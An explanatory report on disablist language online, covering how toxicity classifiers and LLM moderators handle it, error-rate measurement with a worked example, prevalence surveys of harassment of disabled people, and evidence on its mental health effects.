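# Disablist language and automated content moderation: what classifiers miss, what they wrongly flag, and how to test them fairly

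## What is disablist language, and how does software decide what to do with it?

Disablist language attacks, demeans or patronises people because they are disabled. It ranges from slurs and threats to compliments that most bystanders would take for kindness. Much of it appears on social media, where software now does a large part of content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation decisions on most major platforms as partly or fully automated. The software lets through abuse of disabled people, and it also flags some harmless posts that merely mention a disability.

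### Disability, ableism and four comments

On the medical view, a disability is a condition of a person's body or mind, which doctors try to treat or manage. On the social view, people have impairments, but they are disabled by a world built without them in mind, with its stairs, unreadable websites and wary employers. An estimated 1.3 billion people have a significant disability. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) say they think this figure is too low because it only partly counts people whose disability comes from ageing, injury or trauma.

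The two views contribute to a long argument about what to call people. "Person with a disability" puts the person first and treats the disability as one fact among many about them. It is common in American official writing, and the United Nations chose a version of it for its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. British campaigners tend to prefer "disabled person" because, on the social view, society does the disabling. Many autistic and Deaf people also put the identity first, but for a different reason, which is that they regard autism or deafness as part of who they are. Neither form is an insult, and many people use both. From here on, this report uses "disabled person" except in quotations and titles.

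Ableism is the belief, often unspoken, that a disabled body or mind is worth less than a typical one. Disablist language expresses that belief. Many researchers call it "ableist speech", and the two terms mean the same thing here.

Four short comments show how far the range stretches:

- "You are the r-word." (A slur. The masked word was once a medical term for intellectual disability.)
- "Someone should tip you out of that wheelchair." (A threat.)
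- "Funny how you can walk when you want to." (An accusation of faking.)
- "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability." (Praise that demeans, because it treats an ordinary life as a feat.)

The first and last examples come from Phutane and colleagues' collection of 200 social media comments; the middle two are invented. The slur and the threat are explicit disablism, which also includes wishing someone dead. The other two are implicit disablism, which takes the form of pity, disbelief, intrusive questions or demeaning praise and contains no hostile words.

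The line between explicit and implicit ableism can be hard to draw. Phutane and colleagues drew it partly by intention, coding a comment as explicit when the hatred seemed deliberate and as implicit when the ableism seemed unintended. Of the 175 comments they considered ableist, they coded 62 as explicit and 113 as implicit. Their team agreed only moderately about which was which (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Intention is hard to judge from a single line of text. Someone who accuses a wheelchair user of faking may intend to hurt them without using any offensive words. Wording is a safer guide than intention, and it is also what the software has to work with.

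### One comment on its way through

Suppose a wheelchair user posts a holiday photo, and a stranger writes underneath: "Funny how you can walk when you want to."

The platform first passes the text to a model that scores it. In older, simpler systems, the model is a toxicity classifier, which returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find the text toxic or hateful. A score of 0.8 means that roughly eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. It doesn't measure how badly the comment would hurt the person who receives it. Suppose this comment scores 0.30. In the most basic set-up, the classifier receives only the sentence, without the photo or the rest of the thread, and the sentence alone contains little that would raise the score.

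A large platform may run its own classifier, while a smaller site can rent one through a moderation API, an online service that returns scores for the text the site sends it. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of these, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud and Google's sister company Jigsaw. Two were free, and Microsoft charged 40 cents per thousand calls. Customers get black-box access, which means they can query the model as often as they pay for but can't inspect its design or weights. They may also have to choose which scores to act on, since a service like Jigsaw's Perspective returns separate scores for things like profanity and threats.

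Next, the platform compares the score with a threshold, the score above which it acts. If the threshold is 0.70, the comment under the photo stays up. If it had scored above 0.70, the platform could have removed it, hidden it behind a warning, demoted it so that fewer people saw it, or sent it to a human moderator. Platforms can combine these actions, for instance by automatically removing everything above 0.95 and queuing anything between 0.70 and 0.95 for a moderator. A comment below the threshold is checked again mainly if someone reports it, and an author whose post was removed can appeal.

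Setting the threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate, and the customer of a moderation API usually has to make that choice. A site that copies a threshold from a tutorial is still making a policy decision, even if no one there realizes it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers much better guidance on setting the threshold.

### Labels or a written rule

A toxicity classifier learns from examples. Annotators, the people who label texts for training or testing, mark thousands or millions of comments as toxic or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores match their labels. According to Phutane and colleagues, Perspective's training drew on more than 63 million Wikipedia comments. The model's rule is whatever pattern best reproduces the annotators' judgements. Nobody writes this rule down, and to change it the developer has to collect new labels and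 train the model again.

The question annotators are asked also matters. Under the definition that Perspective made standard, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is narrower. Hartmann and colleagues define it as a discriminatory act against a group, and it can be polite. A comment telling a blind stranger how brave she is to go shopping isn't rude in any ordinary sense, so an annotator could follow the toxicity definition faithfully and mark it as fine.

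A language-model moderator is a general large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which the platform gives an instruction along with the comment. The instruction might contain the platform's whole harassment policy and a question about whether the comment breaks it and why. The model can return a verdict, a score and a paragraph of reasons. To change the rule, somebody edits the instruction. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes other uses of LLMs in moderation, including flagging, detecting patterns of behaviour and notifying users.

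An LLM can be given a written rule that mentions accusations of faking a disability, and if it takes in a whole thread, it has at least some chance of telling an insult from a quotation of one. But the reason it gives for a verdict is also generated text, which can be fluent and wrong and may not describe how the model reached that verdict. The verdict also depends on the wording of the instruction. If the instruction only asks whether a comment is "ableist" and doesn't define the word, the rule is again left unstated.

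### Counting the mistakes

Under-moderation means leaving abuse up. It is measured by the false negative rate (FNR), the share of abusive texts that the system passes as harmless. Over-moderation means acting on harmless texts, and it is measured by the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts that the system flags. The example below uses invented scores for ten comments to show how the two rates behave.

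| Comment | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You r-word." | abusive | 0.95 |
| "Someone should tip you out of that wheelchair." | abusive | 0.80 |
| "A man on the bus called me the r-word today." | harmless | 0.75 |
| "People like you shouldn't have children." | abusive | 0.60 |
| "I'm blind. Which phone should I buy?" | harmless | 0.45 |
| "That referee was a joke." | harmless | 0.40 |
| "Funny how you can walk when you want to." | abusive | 0.30 |
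| "My sister and I are girls with epilepsy." | harmless | 0.20 |
| "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability." | abusive | 0.10 |
| "Does the museum have a lift?" | harmless | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system flags the top three comments. It misses three of the five abusive comments, so the FNR is 60%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, so the FPR is 20%. With a threshold of 0.25, it misses only the demeaning praise (FNR 20%) but flags the man on the bus, the blind shopper and the football fan (FPR 60%). The platform chooses the threshold, so it can change these error rates without changing the classifier.

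To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Five abusive and five harmless comments make 25 pairs. The slur and the threat each outscore all five harmless comments, the remark about children outscores four, the accusation of faking outscores two, and the praise outscores one. The abusive comment therefore scores higher in 17 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.68. A perfect AUC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

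However, a single AUC can hide large differences between explicit and implicit abuse. For the three explicit comments alone, it rises to 14 pairs out of 15, or 0.93, which most developers would be glad to publish. For the two implicit comments, it is 3 out of 10, which is worse than chance. If a classifier ranks demeaning praise below a plain statement that two sisters have epilepsy, no threshold can flag the praise without also flagging the statement. All of these figures also depend on the middle column, and people don't all agree on what counts as abuse.

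### What platforms use at the end of 2026

Perspective still works in early December 2026, but it will stay active only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw took its last requests for access in February and won't help customers migrate directly to anything else. It says that AI has advanced and fewer people want a standalone tool for this job. Phutane and colleagues put Perspective's traffic at more than 500 million requests a day, with Reddit and *The New York Times* among its users. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers came to treat its scores as a benchmark, even as a kind of ground truth. Much of the published evidence on disability and toxicity scores therefore concerns a product that nobody will be able to query after this month.

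Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving to large language models (LLMs) for content enforcement. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for this work and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on LLMs. Meta's fuller account, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), describes a phased rollout in which staff compare each model's decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers and deploy it only once it consistently does better than current methods. People will still write the policies and make the most serious decisions, such as final appeals over accounts Meta has disabled and reports to the police. The early results in the same document cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation,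 but not hate speech or disability.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that LLMs have replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta wants them to handle nine in ten tasks for certain content types by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same newspaper, says that LLMs replaced that half in 2025. These figures cover human review, not how many of the older classifiers Meta has switched off, and Meta's March announcements give no number for that. A comment on Instagram today might well go first to a classifier and then to an LLM instead of a contractor.

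Whether the new systems are better is disputed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement from *The Guardian* that in Meta's latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more actual violations. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages over everything it enforces, and an average can improve while decisions on a small and difficult category get worse.

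The same caution applies to the error rate in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Nearly all of that content came nowhere close to breaking a rule. Meta counts the total in hundreds of billions of pieces, so 0.1% would still be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals, and the percentage doesn't show how many of them were posts about disability.

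The Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has pressed on exactly this lack of detail. Days after the March announcement its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results. In October the Board went further and opened a research project on LLM moderation across the industry, which will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public for comments on six matters:

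- how LLM moderation compares with existing classifiers and human reviewers;
- how to design such systems, including when to pass a case to a person;
- how to let a model use context without bias or invented facts;
- how well the models handle images, video, audio and languages with little training data;
- what users should learn about a decision, and how they can appeal it;
- how outsiders might test and audit the systems.

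Disability doesn't appear by name in any of the six, although the questions about bias and auditing leave plenty of room for it.

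## What abuse do disabled people meet online, and how common is it?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about disablist abuse by asking the people who receive it. Outsiders can't see private messages, and a remark like "Funny how you can walk when you want to" means little to them unless they know who received it. But people who volunteer to talk about abuse have usually experienced it, so interviews show what forms it takes but are a poor guide to how common it is. Estimating that requires population surveys, whose questions are much blunter.

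### Slights, slurs and threats

Heung, Phutane and colleagues interviewed 20 disabled people for *Nothing Micro About It* (2022). All were active on social media and open there about their disability, and their conditions included visual impairments, epilepsy, autism and depression. The researchers asked about microaggressions, subtle slights based on a stereotype, which roughly match implicit disablism. They sorted the answers into 12 types. According to Cornell University's press release, *Online microaggressions strongly impact disabled users* (2022), patronising comments such as "You're so inspiring" were the most common. Strangers also expressed surprise that a disabled adult lived alone, guessed at what someone could do or wear, and told people with invisible conditions that they weren't disabled.

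Most of these types also occur offline, but two were new. One was being ignored, when other users did not reply to a disabled person's posts. The other was exclusion, either through moderation itself or through inaccessible content, such as photos posted without alt text, the written description that a screen reader reads aloud. A classifier has nothing to score in either case.

Two years later much of the same team turned to overt hate, and to people with an audience. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified*, surveyed 50 disabled content creators in the United States, Canada and Europe, among them gamers, athletes and activists, and then interviewed 20 of them for an hour each. They asked the interviewees to bring screenshots if they could, which guards a little against faulty memory. Of the 50, 96% had received hate or harassment because of their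 disability. Few were celebrities (28 had fewer than 10,000 followers). The team sorted the abuse into 11 types in five groups:

| Group | Types | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and derogatory language | short slurs; disability used as an insult | telling a queer disabled woman that she is "double handicapped" |
| Violent and eugenic speech | threats and urging to self-harm; dehumanising remarks; eugenic remarks | "there is a market for razors and ropes", under a video of a service dog |
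| Questioning ability, denying access | disability treated as inability; hostility to accessibility | calling a deaf parent "ill-equipped" to raise a child |
| Mockery and disbelief | mocking a disability; accusations of faking | posing as a creator's cousin to vouch that she was faking |
| Objectifying the body | attacks on appearance; sexual harassment and fetishisation | telling a woman who joined a dance challenge that she looked like a demon |

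A single comment often fits several types of abuse. Small things set off the abuse. When one man shared a wheelchair-accessible tabletop game he had made, people told him to kill himself. Some abusers didn't fit the usual picture of a troll. Climate activists told a creator who needs plastic straws because of a disability that it might be better if disabled people died.

In the survey, creators also rated how often they received hate, from "never" to "always". In Heung and colleagues' statistical model of 48 creators' answers, an LGBTQ creator had an 81% chance of answering "often" or "always", against 34% for other creators. The odds are about eight times as high, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from under 2 to almost 40. LGBTQ creators in this sample clearly reported more frequent hate, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Race and gender had no significant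 effect in the model, though a sample of 48 could easily miss one.

None of this shows how much of the abuse is explicit and how much is implicit. Phutane and colleagues' collection has nearly two implicit comments for every explicit one, but they built it largely by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called out ableism. So it reflects the abuse people object to in public, which may differ a good deal from the abuse they receive.

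### What is particular to disability

Racist abuse seldom starts by denying that its target belongs to the group. Disablist abuse often does. Many disabilities are invisible or vary from day to day, and being disabled can bring money, parking or help, so an accuser can pose as the defender of the people who really need them. One creator read that she was taking resources away from the "real disabled people". Another has a rare syndrome, and her harasser circulated false articles according to which people with it die before 16, so that her being alive became evidence against her. (She knows people in their fifties who have it.)

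The accusation is hard to answer because proving a disability to strangers means disclosing medical details, and creators who said they were disabled were mocked for it.

One harasser, posing on Facebook as a creator's daughter, wrote that the creator collected "a check every month" yet could put up a tent at a farmers' market. In Britain, anyone who suspects someone of benefit fraud can also report them to the government anonymously through a web form, which may lead to an investigation. Moderators won't see a false report or the harm it causes, because both occur off the platform. None of the surveys discussed below asked about such reports, so their frequency is unknown.

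Strangers also ask disabled people medical and sexual questions that they would hardly ask anyone else, such as whether they can have sex. In the creators' survey, 39 of the 50 had experienced sexual harassment, though not all of it concerned disability. Some came from "devotees", people with a fetish for disabled bodies, who flooded one creator's business account with messages and scared off her real followers. Another woman described men who pretended on Facebook to be disabled, asked about something like scoliosis, and then sent an unsolicited explicit photo. The question would look innocent to any software that checked it alone.

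Some abuse echoes eugenics, the idea of improving a population by controlling who gets to be born. Disabled people are told that they should have been aborted or shouldn't have children. One disabled woman told another that it was selfish for some disabled people to reproduce. Creators noticed more violent remarks of every kind during the pandemic, when those who argued for masks and vaccines were told that disabled people were selfish for wanting protection. Eugenic remarks often use terms from biology and may contain no insult. Heung and colleagues point out that a moderator who doesn't know the history may think "survival of the fittest" is harmless.

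### How common it is

Several surveys compare disabled people with others. *Fighting the tide* (Burton, Lister and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 5,304 Australian adults surveyed in November 2022 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. About 1,040 reported a disability or a similar difficulty that had lasted six months or longer. eSafety also surveyed 2,302 children aged 10 to 17 in late 2024 and early 2025, and published the results in *How common are personal experiences of online hate among children in Australia*. Disability Support Guide's *For people with disability their stories triumph over online abuse* gives figures from another eSafety survey of young people, which used a broader question.

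The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, based *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) on a survey of 2,479 US adults in early 2024. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom cites 2024 research on "online harms", which include scams and misinformation as well as abuse.

| Survey | What respondents had met | Disabled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
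| eSafety Commissioner, Australian children | hate aimed at them, past year | 23% | 15% (all children) |
| Burton and colleagues, Australian adults | hate aimed at them, past year | 25% | 16% |
| ADL, US adults | severe harassment, past year | 31% | 19% |
| ADL, US adults | any harassment, past year | 45% | 36% |
| Disability Support Guide, Australian young people | hurtful or nasty treatment, past year | almost 60% | 45% (national average) |
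| Ofcom, UK internet users | any online harm | 76% | 64% |

The reported rate of harassment depends mostly on the survey question. ADL counts a single offensive name as harassment, and reserves "severe" for acts such as threats, stalking, sexual harassment and publishing someone's private details. The gap between disabled and non-disabled people varies less, from 8 to 15 percentage points across the questions.

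These figures cover abuse for any reason, and most of the hate that disabled adults report isn't, in their view, about disability. Among disabled Australian adults who had been targeted, 23% gave disability as a reason, compared with 3% of other targets. Slightly more named their political views (27%) or their age (25%). Since 25% of disabled adults were targeted within a year, roughly 6% of all disabled adults experienced hate over their disability in that time. For disabled children the figure is 12%. Part of that difference may come from the questionnaires. eSafety asked children about each characteristic in turn, which tends to help people remember incidents, whereas it asked adults a general question about hate before asking the reason.

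I would treat even the 12% as a low estimate of disablist language.

When pollsters ask about hate or threats, few people will think to mention comments like "You're so inspiring", so the statistics include little of the form of abuse that the 2022 interviewees reported most often.

Disabled people may also meet more abuse because they spend more time online. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in autumn 2025, and found that children with additional needs met more bullying and abusive comments but also spent more time online. Burton and colleagues allowed for age, gender and sexual orientation when they tested the Australian gap, but not for hours online. However, many disabled people have stayed off social media altogether, so an average over all disabled people would understate the risk to those who use it. A British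 parliamentary report, *Online abuse and the experience of disabled people*, cites official figures from 2017 in which 49% of disabled people had recently used social media, compared with 71% of others.

### Why academic estimates run from 2% to 41.7%

Health researchers use the word cybervictimisation for the experience of being repeatedly harassed, bullied, stalked or subjected to hate online. *Cybervictimization of Adults With Long-term Conditions* (Alhaboby, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier systematic review by Alhaboby and colleagues, which covered 10 studies and 3,070 people with chronic conditions or disabilities. The share who had experienced cybervictimisation ranged from 2% to 41.7%, which is too wide a range to be much use as an estimate.

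Definitions of online abuse differ. Cyberbullying implies that the bully has some power over the victim, and cyberstalking implies persistence. In their survey, Alhaboby and colleagues required "unwanted repeated contact", so they wouldn't count a single vicious comment from a stranger, though ADL would. The figures also depend on the period covered: 43% of disabled Australian children had at some point been targets of online hate, nearly twice the figure for the past year.

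The people in the 10 studies were between 6 and 71 years old, and a school study measures rather different experiences from a study of adults on Facebook. Children may be bullied by classmates who have watched them use an inhaler or an insulin pump, whereas 64% of the disabled Australian adults who had encountered online hate had encountered it from strangers.

Recruitment probably matters as much as either. Alhaboby and colleagues found a rate of 45.4% among British adults recruited partly through victim support groups, and Heung and colleagues found 96% among creators with public accounts. Neither figure contradicts the 25% from Australia, because people in victim support groups are more likely to have been abused, and creators with public accounts are exposed to more strangers. Some of the studies in the review were also tiny. The smallest had a sample of 42, so if the true rate were 40%,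 chance alone could move the estimate by about 15 points in either direction.

The population surveys give a better general idea of the risk to disabled adults, even though their respondents also come from volunteer panels.

### The r-word and AI-generated video

In ADL's surveys, the share of disabled Americans who had experienced any harassment in the past year rose from 35% in 2023 to 45% in 2024, and the share who had experienced severe harassment rose from 20% to 31%. Disability as a reason for harassment rose from 4% to 12%. ADL recruited extra respondents from several minority groups but not extra disabled respondents, so these one-year increases deserve some caution.

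There is less evidence on what has happened since. Neogi (2025), in *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability*, describes podcasters who use the r-word freely and celebrate its return as a "great cultural victory". The piece is an opinion article by a technology lawyer and gives no counts. The r-word was already the slur that creators mentioned most often to Heung and colleagues, so the change Neogi describes is in who will say it publicly and with pride.

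Counting how often a disablist word appears on a platform wouldn't show how common abuse of disabled people is. The total would also include insults aimed at politicians and referees, and posts by disabled people who quote the word to object to it. A useful count would have to separate these uses, which is difficult for moderation software.

Neogi also describes AI-generated videos in which the physicist Stephen Hawking, who used a wheelchair and died in 2018, suffers elaborate violence, including being thrown around a wrestling ring. Again, there are no figures for how many exist or how many people have watched them. A text classifier could process only the caption, which may contain no abusive language.

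Such a video has no living target, and older forms of mockery can also lack one in a looser sense. Neogi's example is an Indian meme that ridicules stammering with a doctored picture of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, who had played a character with a stammer. Platforms treated it as bullying of the actor. The meme mocked people who stammer, but nobody had addressed it to them, so they might well answer "no" if a pollster asked whether anyone had targeted them.

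Surveys that ask people what they have seen come closer to measuring how common this abuse is. In the eSafety Commissioner's 2024–25 survey, 30% of Australian children had at some point seen hate against disabled people, and 21% of all the children had seen it in the past year. The fieldwork ended about nine months before Neogi's article, so the answers could serve as a baseline if the regulator repeats the question. The comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because since December 2025 Australian law has required the larger platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

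## What does online harassment do to disabled people's mental health?

Disabled people who have been harassed online report depression, anxiety and worse physical health, and many blame the harassment. It is hard to check whether they are right because most researchers have questioned people only once, after the abuse began. Few studies look specifically at disablist language. Most cover all kinds of cybervictimisation, including abuse from an ex-husband or a manager that may have little to do with disability.

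### Adults with long-term conditions

The fullest figures for adults come from a British survey that Alhaboby and colleagues ran from September 2015 to March 2017. All 152 participants had a long-term condition, such as diabetes, asthma or depression, and 102 considered themselves disabled. Sixty-nine participants had experienced cybervictimisation. Some questions covered self-management, the daily work of living with a condition, which includes taking medicine, testing blood sugar, avoiding triggers and attending appointments. Of the 54 victims who answered a question about the effect on self-management, 33 (61%) said the harassment had affected how they managed their condition.

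Of the 32 victims who gave details, 22 were always or usually too scared to exercise outdoors. Eighteen had at least sometimes ignored their medication because of the harassment, and 22 had at least sometimes taken more than usual.

The survey also included a standard six-question scale of people's confidence in managing a chronic disease. Victims filled it in twice at one sitting, once as they remembered feeling before the harassment and once as they felt now. Confidence was lower afterwards for 38 of 55 victims (69%), higher for seven and unchanged for ten. But the earlier ratings relied on memory, and the quarter of victims who were still being harassed when they answered may have remembered the time before as better than it was. Confidence may also have fallen because many chronic conditions get worse over the years. The researchers report no such pair of ratings for the 83 participants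 who weren't victims, so it is impossible to tell how far confidence would have fallen without the harassment.

Another problem is that the survey recruited partly through victim support groups, which people tend to join when the harm has been serious. Only 152 of the 222 people who consented completed more than half the questions, and those with the most to report had the strongest reason to continue. Even in a random sample, 54 answers would give the 61% figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

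Sixteen of the 17 victims who had felt extreme fear or distress reported an effect on self-management, compared with one of the eight who had felt none. The evidence for a link with duration is weaker. The researchers' first test found no significant link between how long the harassment had lasted and whether it disrupted self-management (p = 0.20). They found one (p = 0.03) only after regrouping the answers into "up to a year" and "more than a year".

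In a companion study, *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, Alhaboby, Evans and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 victims recruited through the survey, all but one of them women. A woman with epilepsy described having nearly 30 seizures in one week, which she attributed to stress and which put her in hospital. Another, with diabetes, forgot her blood tests when the messages were coming in. A third, with psoriatic arthritis, gave up trying to manage it, took too many painkillers and had no plan for about 18 months. Other interviewees developed migraines, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Several felt helpless, and most found that people disappeared from their lives, sometimes after hinting that the victim was to blame. However, one woman with a congenital bone disease saw no link between the harassment and her physical health.

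Some harassers rang the disability benefits hotline to claim that a victim was faking her disability, and officials suspended her payments until she could prove otherwise. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

Interviews can establish the order of events in a person's life, which questionnaires usually can't. But these interviews rely on people's own accounts, and the researchers didn't clinically verify their illnesses. Several of the harassers were former partners, and two were managers at work. A woman whose ex-husband stalks her, for example, may have PTSD for reasons that go well beyond his online messages. Disability hate or discrimination was part of the main experience in only four of the 13 cases.

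Only 13 of the 53 victims in the survey had told their general practitioner about the harassment. Some interviewees were embarrassed, and others didn't think of it as a health matter. For *Healthcare Consultations for People with Chronic Conditions and Disabilities*, Alhaboby, Rouse and colleagues (2025) surveyed 118 British health professionals in 2023. Forty of them had met a patient with a chronic condition or disability who complained of online abuse. Of those 40, 33 said the patient had reported an effect on their health, and the other seven weren't sure. Effects on mental health came up most often, followed by effects on social life.

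This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who mostly see patients when they are ill, so the 33 out of 40 can't be read as the share of victims whose health suffers. Many of the professionals' written comments came from staff who had never met such a patient. One man thought victims "should all man up", and in 23 of the 89 usable comments, the writer thought online abuse had little or no effect on patients or didn't know of any.

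### Adolescents, with comparison groups

Studies of schoolchildren are much larger, and they compare victims with other pupils. *Subjective health complaints in adolescent victims of cyber harassment* (Fridh, Lindström and Rosvall, 2015) analysed a survey of 8,544 Swedish pupils aged about 15. Each pupil received a score between 8 and 40 based on how often they had eight complaints, including headaches, low mood, nervousness and trouble getting to sleep. Pupils who had faced online harassment once in the past year scored a little over 2 points higher than those who had faced none, and those who had faced it several times scored nearly 5 points higher. Both differences are adjusted for disability, smoking, heavy drinking and family background, and also adjusting for bullying at school hardly changed them.

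Disabled pupils (here including those with dyslexia or ADHD) were more likely to be victims. Among boys who had been harassed several times, 42% had a disability, compared with 23% of boys who had not been harassed. Fridh and colleagues only adjusted for disability. Their result means that disability doesn't fully account for the link between harassment and complaints, but we can't tell from it whether disabled pupils suffer more from harassment than their classmates do.

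Bjereld, Augustine and colleagues come closer to answering that in *The association between self-reported psychosomatic complaints and bullying victimisation and disability* (2022), although they studied bullying at school, not online. They sorted about 16,000 Swedish and Finnish pupils into four groups and counted those who had at least two of the same eight complaints several times a week.

| Group | Sweden | Finland |
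|---|---|---|
| Neither bullied nor disabled | 33.7% | 27.0% |
| Bullied, not disabled | 66.0% | 52.9% |
| Disabled, not bullied | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| Bullied and disabled | 81.9% | 73.4% |

Pupils who were both bullied and disabled were the worst off in both countries, but the table doesn't show that bullying affects disabled pupils more. In Sweden, the gap between bullied and non-bullied pupils was 32 points among non-disabled pupils and 20 among disabled pupils. In Finland, the gaps were 26 and 14. The smaller gaps among disabled pupils don't show that bullying affects them less, either. Most disabled pupils who weren't bullied already had two frequent complaints, so the measure couldn't detect whether bullying made disabled pupils like them worse, and only 171 pupils were both bullied and disabled.

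Research on autistic adolescents deals with online abuse more directly. Wright and Wachs (2019), in *Does Peer Rejection Moderate the Associations among Cyberbullying Victimization, Depression, and Anxiety*, gave questionnaires to 128 autistic pupils at 16 American middle schools. Pupils who reported more cyberbullying also reported more depression (a correlation of 0.30) and more anxiety (0.26). They also reported more face-to-face bullying (0.51), so Wright and Wachs held that constant, along with gender and rejection by classmates. A pupil one standard deviation higher on cyberbullying was then still about 0.2 standard deviations higher on both depression and anxiety.

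That adjusted figure doesn't fit the correlations in the same paper. Recalculating it from those correlations gives about 0.11 for both outcomes, which is not distinguishable from zero in a sample of 128. The recalculation leaves out gender, but this makes little difference because boys and girls had almost the same scores. The simple correlation between cyberbullying and depression still holds, but the paper is weak evidence that cyberbullying adds anything to face-to-face bullying. Wright and Wachs also found that the link with depression was significant only among pupils whom many classmates disliked. The study had no non-autistic comparison group, and depression scores were within the normal range.

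Other research on autism has similar findings but isn't specifically about the internet. The systematic review *Autism, bullying, and mental health* cites a study by Chou and colleagues of 219 autistic adolescents, in which victims of bullying had significantly more depression and anxiety than the others. *Outcomes of Experiencing Interpersonal Violence in Autism* (Cooke, Ridgway and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies of 3,647 autistic people of all ages and counted any harmful act, from psychological abuse to sexual assault, as violence. Victims scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on symptoms such as depression and anxiety, which would put the average victim above roughly three quarters of non-victims. The difference for suicidal thoughts and behaviour was almost as large, at 0.63. All nine studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the violence and the symptoms at the same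 time.

### How harassment could damage health

Online harassment harms mental health most directly by causing fear. After a threatening message, a victim can start to wait for the next one, sleep badly and stop going out. The stress may then set off symptoms of a condition she already has, as the woman with epilepsy believed. In the British survey, 60 of 68 victims reported some fear or distress. Rumination, or going over the same painful thoughts repeatedly, could prolong the stress long after the messages stop. Wright and Wachs suggest that autistic adolescents may be especially prone to rumination, but they didn't measure it. *The impact of cyberbullying on mental health outcomes amongst university students*, a systematic review of students in general, found four studies that linked cybervictimisation with symptoms such as distress, excessive rumination or loneliness.

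Harassment can also harm mental health by isolating the victim. Someone who is often too ill to leave the house may have most of her friends online, and if she follows advice to block everyone and log off, she may lose touch with them. The abuse may also come from inside the community, and nine of the 68 victims met it in online health forums. One interviewee, who has chronic fatigue and pain, left a support group after other members turned on her. A nutritionist in the survey of professionals described patients whose posts were put on "fake illness" pages, where strangers hounded them until they withdrew from other people. (Wrongful removals can also push disabled people into silence.) Losing friends may then leave the victim less able to cope with the next attack. Among the Swedish boys who had faced harassment several times, complaints were 6.2 points higher for those who couldn't easily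 talk to friends about a problem, but only 3.7 points higher for those who could. Fridh and colleagues found no such difference among girls.

Harassment can also interrupt treatment. The woman with diabetes explained that when messages stressed her, she might not feel hungry, and if she didn't eat, she skipped the blood test that went with the meal. Missing a few tests may be harmless, but months without a treatment plan may well do damage, and pain or exhaustion from a badly managed condition can lower a person's mood. When a false report stops someone's benefits, losing the money adds to the stress.

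Lastly, victims may come to believe what the abusers tell them, which psychologists call internalised stigma. The woman who left her support group lay awake wondering whether her critics were right, and thought "maybe I am lazy". Someone who half believes she is exaggerating may be less likely to call the doctor. Several health professionals thought that shame kept patients from seeking help, though some of them were speculating. Implicit disablism probably matters most here, since accusations of faking and remarks about laziness can make a person doubt her own illness without using a slur. The evidence for this effect is also the weakest, as none of the studies discussed here measured internalised stigma before and after online abuse.

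### Did the harassment come first?

Depression can precede harassment as well as follow it. A depressed teenager may withdraw from friends who would have defended her, or spend more nights online among strangers. Marciano, Schultz and Camerini pooled 56 studies that followed young people over time. According to the summary in *Exploring the Mediating Roles of State and Trait Anxiety*, they found that cyberbullying raised the risk of later depression and anxiety, while depression, anxiety and internet use predicted later cyberbullying. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first. The review *Factors and Psychosocial and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Cyberbullying Victimization* notes the same problem in research on physical health, where cross-sectional studies don't establish that adolescents' health declined after the abuse.

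Earlier mental illness is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out for disabled people, because it may be their disability. In the British survey, 46 of the 152 participants had a mental or behavioural condition. If someone who has had depression for ten years is then harassed, the harassment can't have caused the illness, though it may have made it worse.

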